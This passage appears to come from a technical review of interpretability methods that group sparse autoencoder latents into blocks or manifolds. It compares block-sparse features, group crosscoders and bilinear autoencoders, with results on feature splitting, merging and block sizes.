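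| Method | Mean $R^2$, independent | Mean $R^2$, correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Flat SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Flat SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training recovers much of the difference when features are independent, but less when they are correlated. Partial correlation, which accounts for the other latents as the Ising coupling does, degrades less than ValuePCA, and the BSF's score doesn't change.

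That score is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 in *Structuring Sparsity*. Fel and colleagues reported the best result from a sweep of settings, which may explain part of the gap. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that recovery of some features varied across ten random seeds. Lines, spheres, helices and tori were almost always recovered well, but the remaining shapes, including circles, were recovered well in only some runs. Every feature fitted in a single block in at least one run.

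When a feature split, it was nearly always across exactly two blocks, which were nearly perpendicular. Each block covered some of the feature's directions, whereas tiles cover different regions. In the 83 pairs that the researchers followed through training, both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at about the third pass through the data, grew more similar for a while, and then moved apart. A likely explanation is that each block learns from the inputs on which it fires and so becomes better at what the other misses. The researchers say they don't fully understand the effect.

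Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not remove the splitting. Raising the number of active blocks made it worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature was split. TopK SAEs and SASA also spread features more widely when more units were active.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the BSF selects blocks. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose directions overlap by more than 0.1 with one already accepted. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together, so each learns to reconstruct the whole feature and they become more alike. Once their overlap passes 0.5, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent. In a language model, the rule could do harm by also stopping two different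 features from appearing together if their subspaces overlapped by more than 0.1.

Blocks also merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated lines in one three-dimensional block. This would hardly lower the recovery score, because when one of the lines is present, each of the other two has only about a 2.4 per cent chance of being present. If all features have the same average size, a block containing three lines could still score about 0.95 on each. Merging also weakens the evidence about dimensions, because three equally strong lines in one block give a stable rank of 3 even if no concept is three-dimensional.

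Matching block sizes to the dimensions of features should help, so the researchers built a BSF with 128 one-dimensional blocks, 38 two-dimensional blocks and 90 three-dimensional blocks. Ordinary selection picked the larger blocks too often because their coordinate vectors are longer, and one-dimensional features ended up in three-dimensional blocks. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size caused the one-dimensional blocks to be picked too often instead. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension also failed, as did replacing TopK with learned thresholds. An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training did not find it. Once a block of the wrong size has learned a feature, moving that feature to another block raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

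They also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images to text. Removing blocks affected the features those blocks represented. However, most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect.

Training one set of blocks on two models together, as a crosscoder does, made merging more common. A block often held, in different dimensions, one feature found only in the first model and an unrelated feature found only in the second. A single latent can't easily do this, because both features would have to share one activation value. Reserving some blocks for each model made merging much rarer.

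### Latents tied by known symmetries

An earlier design uses a transformation known in advance. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a crosscoder on a layer of Inception-v1 with 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images). The crosscoder takes the activation for the original image and predicts the activations for all 32 versions, so each latent's decoder vector has 32 parts, one for each version.

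If one latent detects a curve at 0 degrees and another detects the same curve at 22.5 degrees, their decoder vectors contain nearly the same parts, shifted by one place. To compare two latents, Gorton tries every such rearrangement and takes the highest cosine similarity. This puts all orientations of a curve in one family, even when their latents have very different directions in the original space. The families largely matched those earlier researchers had found by hand and were more clearly separated than in a standard SAE.

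The parts also show a feature's symmetry. A curve looks the same only after a full turn, while a straight line looks the same after 180 degrees.

The latents in a group crosscoder still fire separately, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, so they still tile the feature, although the tiling is now organised. The method also requires a transformation that someone can apply to the input. Rotating an image is easy, and swapping Monday for Tuesday in a sentence is possible, but the method can't discover a manifold whose transformation nobody has specified.

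### Quadratic latents

An ordinary latent measures how far the activation points along one direction. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) compute each latent by multiplying two such measurements, with no ReLU, which makes it a quadratic function of the activation. They train the autoencoder to reconstruct all the products $x_i x_j$ of the activation's entries.

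Adding two of these latents can produce a detector for a circle. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the colour plane,

$$z = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2 = r^2$$

for every hue at distance $r$ from the centre. This is the squared length of a two-dimensional block, so the combined latent switches on for the whole circle, as a block does. But it doesn't record which colour is present. On its own it rebuilds only half of the squared length of the products in that plane, and the angle needs further latents. An activation and its exact opposite also have identical products, so the code can't separate red from cyan on a circle centred on zero. Researchers recover the position by projecting the original activation onto $w_1$ and $w_2$.

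Dooms and Gauderis found such combinations by adding a narrow layer that forces latents to share capacity, then combining the ten latents that interact most strongly. In one combination from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the first digits of years lay on an off-centre circle. The two researchers inspected about 50 candidates by eye and judged that roughly half had some nonlinear structure.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that learns the grouping. Each latent is a weighted combination of directions from a shared pool, and only 0.1 per cent of all possible weights can be non-zero. One latent can therefore use many directions and another just one, and two latents can share a direction. Unlike SASA and BSFs, the autoencoder needs no preset group size.

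On a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, they compared this version with one that had single-direction latents and one that had no limit on the weights. Reconstruction was worst with single directions and best with no limit. This ordering is weak evidence for manifolds, because each looser version can represent nearly everything the stricter one can. Five dimensions captured most of the latents in the 0.1 per cent version well, but without the limit latents spread over many dimensions, so low-dimensional groups appeared only when the researchers imposed them.

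Autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties shared only 15 to 50 per cent of their individual latents, but the spaces spanned by their latents overlapped by more than 90 per cent when the autoencoders had similar sparsity. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing these latents changes the model's output.

### Choices that grouped designs make

| Design | Size of a unit | One-dimensional features | Coordinates | Axes inside a unit |
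|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | Fixed, with a penalty on rank | Can share a group | Signed | Arbitrary |
| BSF | Fixed | Can share a block | Signed | Arbitrary |
| Group crosscoder | Set by the chosen symmetry | One latent each | Non-negative | None, but transformations have a known order |
| Bilinear, with sparse grouping | Learned | Can have a latent of one direction | Squared, so the overall sign disappears | Set by the weights, unless they are equal |

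Researchers have tested block size most thoroughly, with sweeps in DINOv3 and in SASA for GPT-2. Mixed sizes failed in every form that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried. Bilinear autoencoders learn their sizes, but no experiment here compares them with BSFs on the same planted manifolds, where the learned sizes could be checked for correctness.

Fixed blocks are still weak at representing one-dimensional features. SASA reconstructed planted lines less well than a TopK SAE, and BSFs sometimes merged them. An ungrouped latent suits these features better, so a dictionary needs a way to include both ungrouped latents and blocks.

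The evidence for signed coordinates is less direct, because Fel and colleagues changed SMixAE's signs and its selection rule at the same time. A signed coordinate also treats opposite directions as one feature. This suits a scale from cold to hot, but it combines two unrelated concepts if the model stores them in opposite directions.

Rotation within a block doesn't affect the reconstruction, but it complicates comparisons between training runs. The ten-seed experiment matched blocks by when they fire and did not compare their internal coordinates. Matched blocks from two runs could both represent colour but place red at different angles, so a researcher would have to align the two planes before comparing individual hues.
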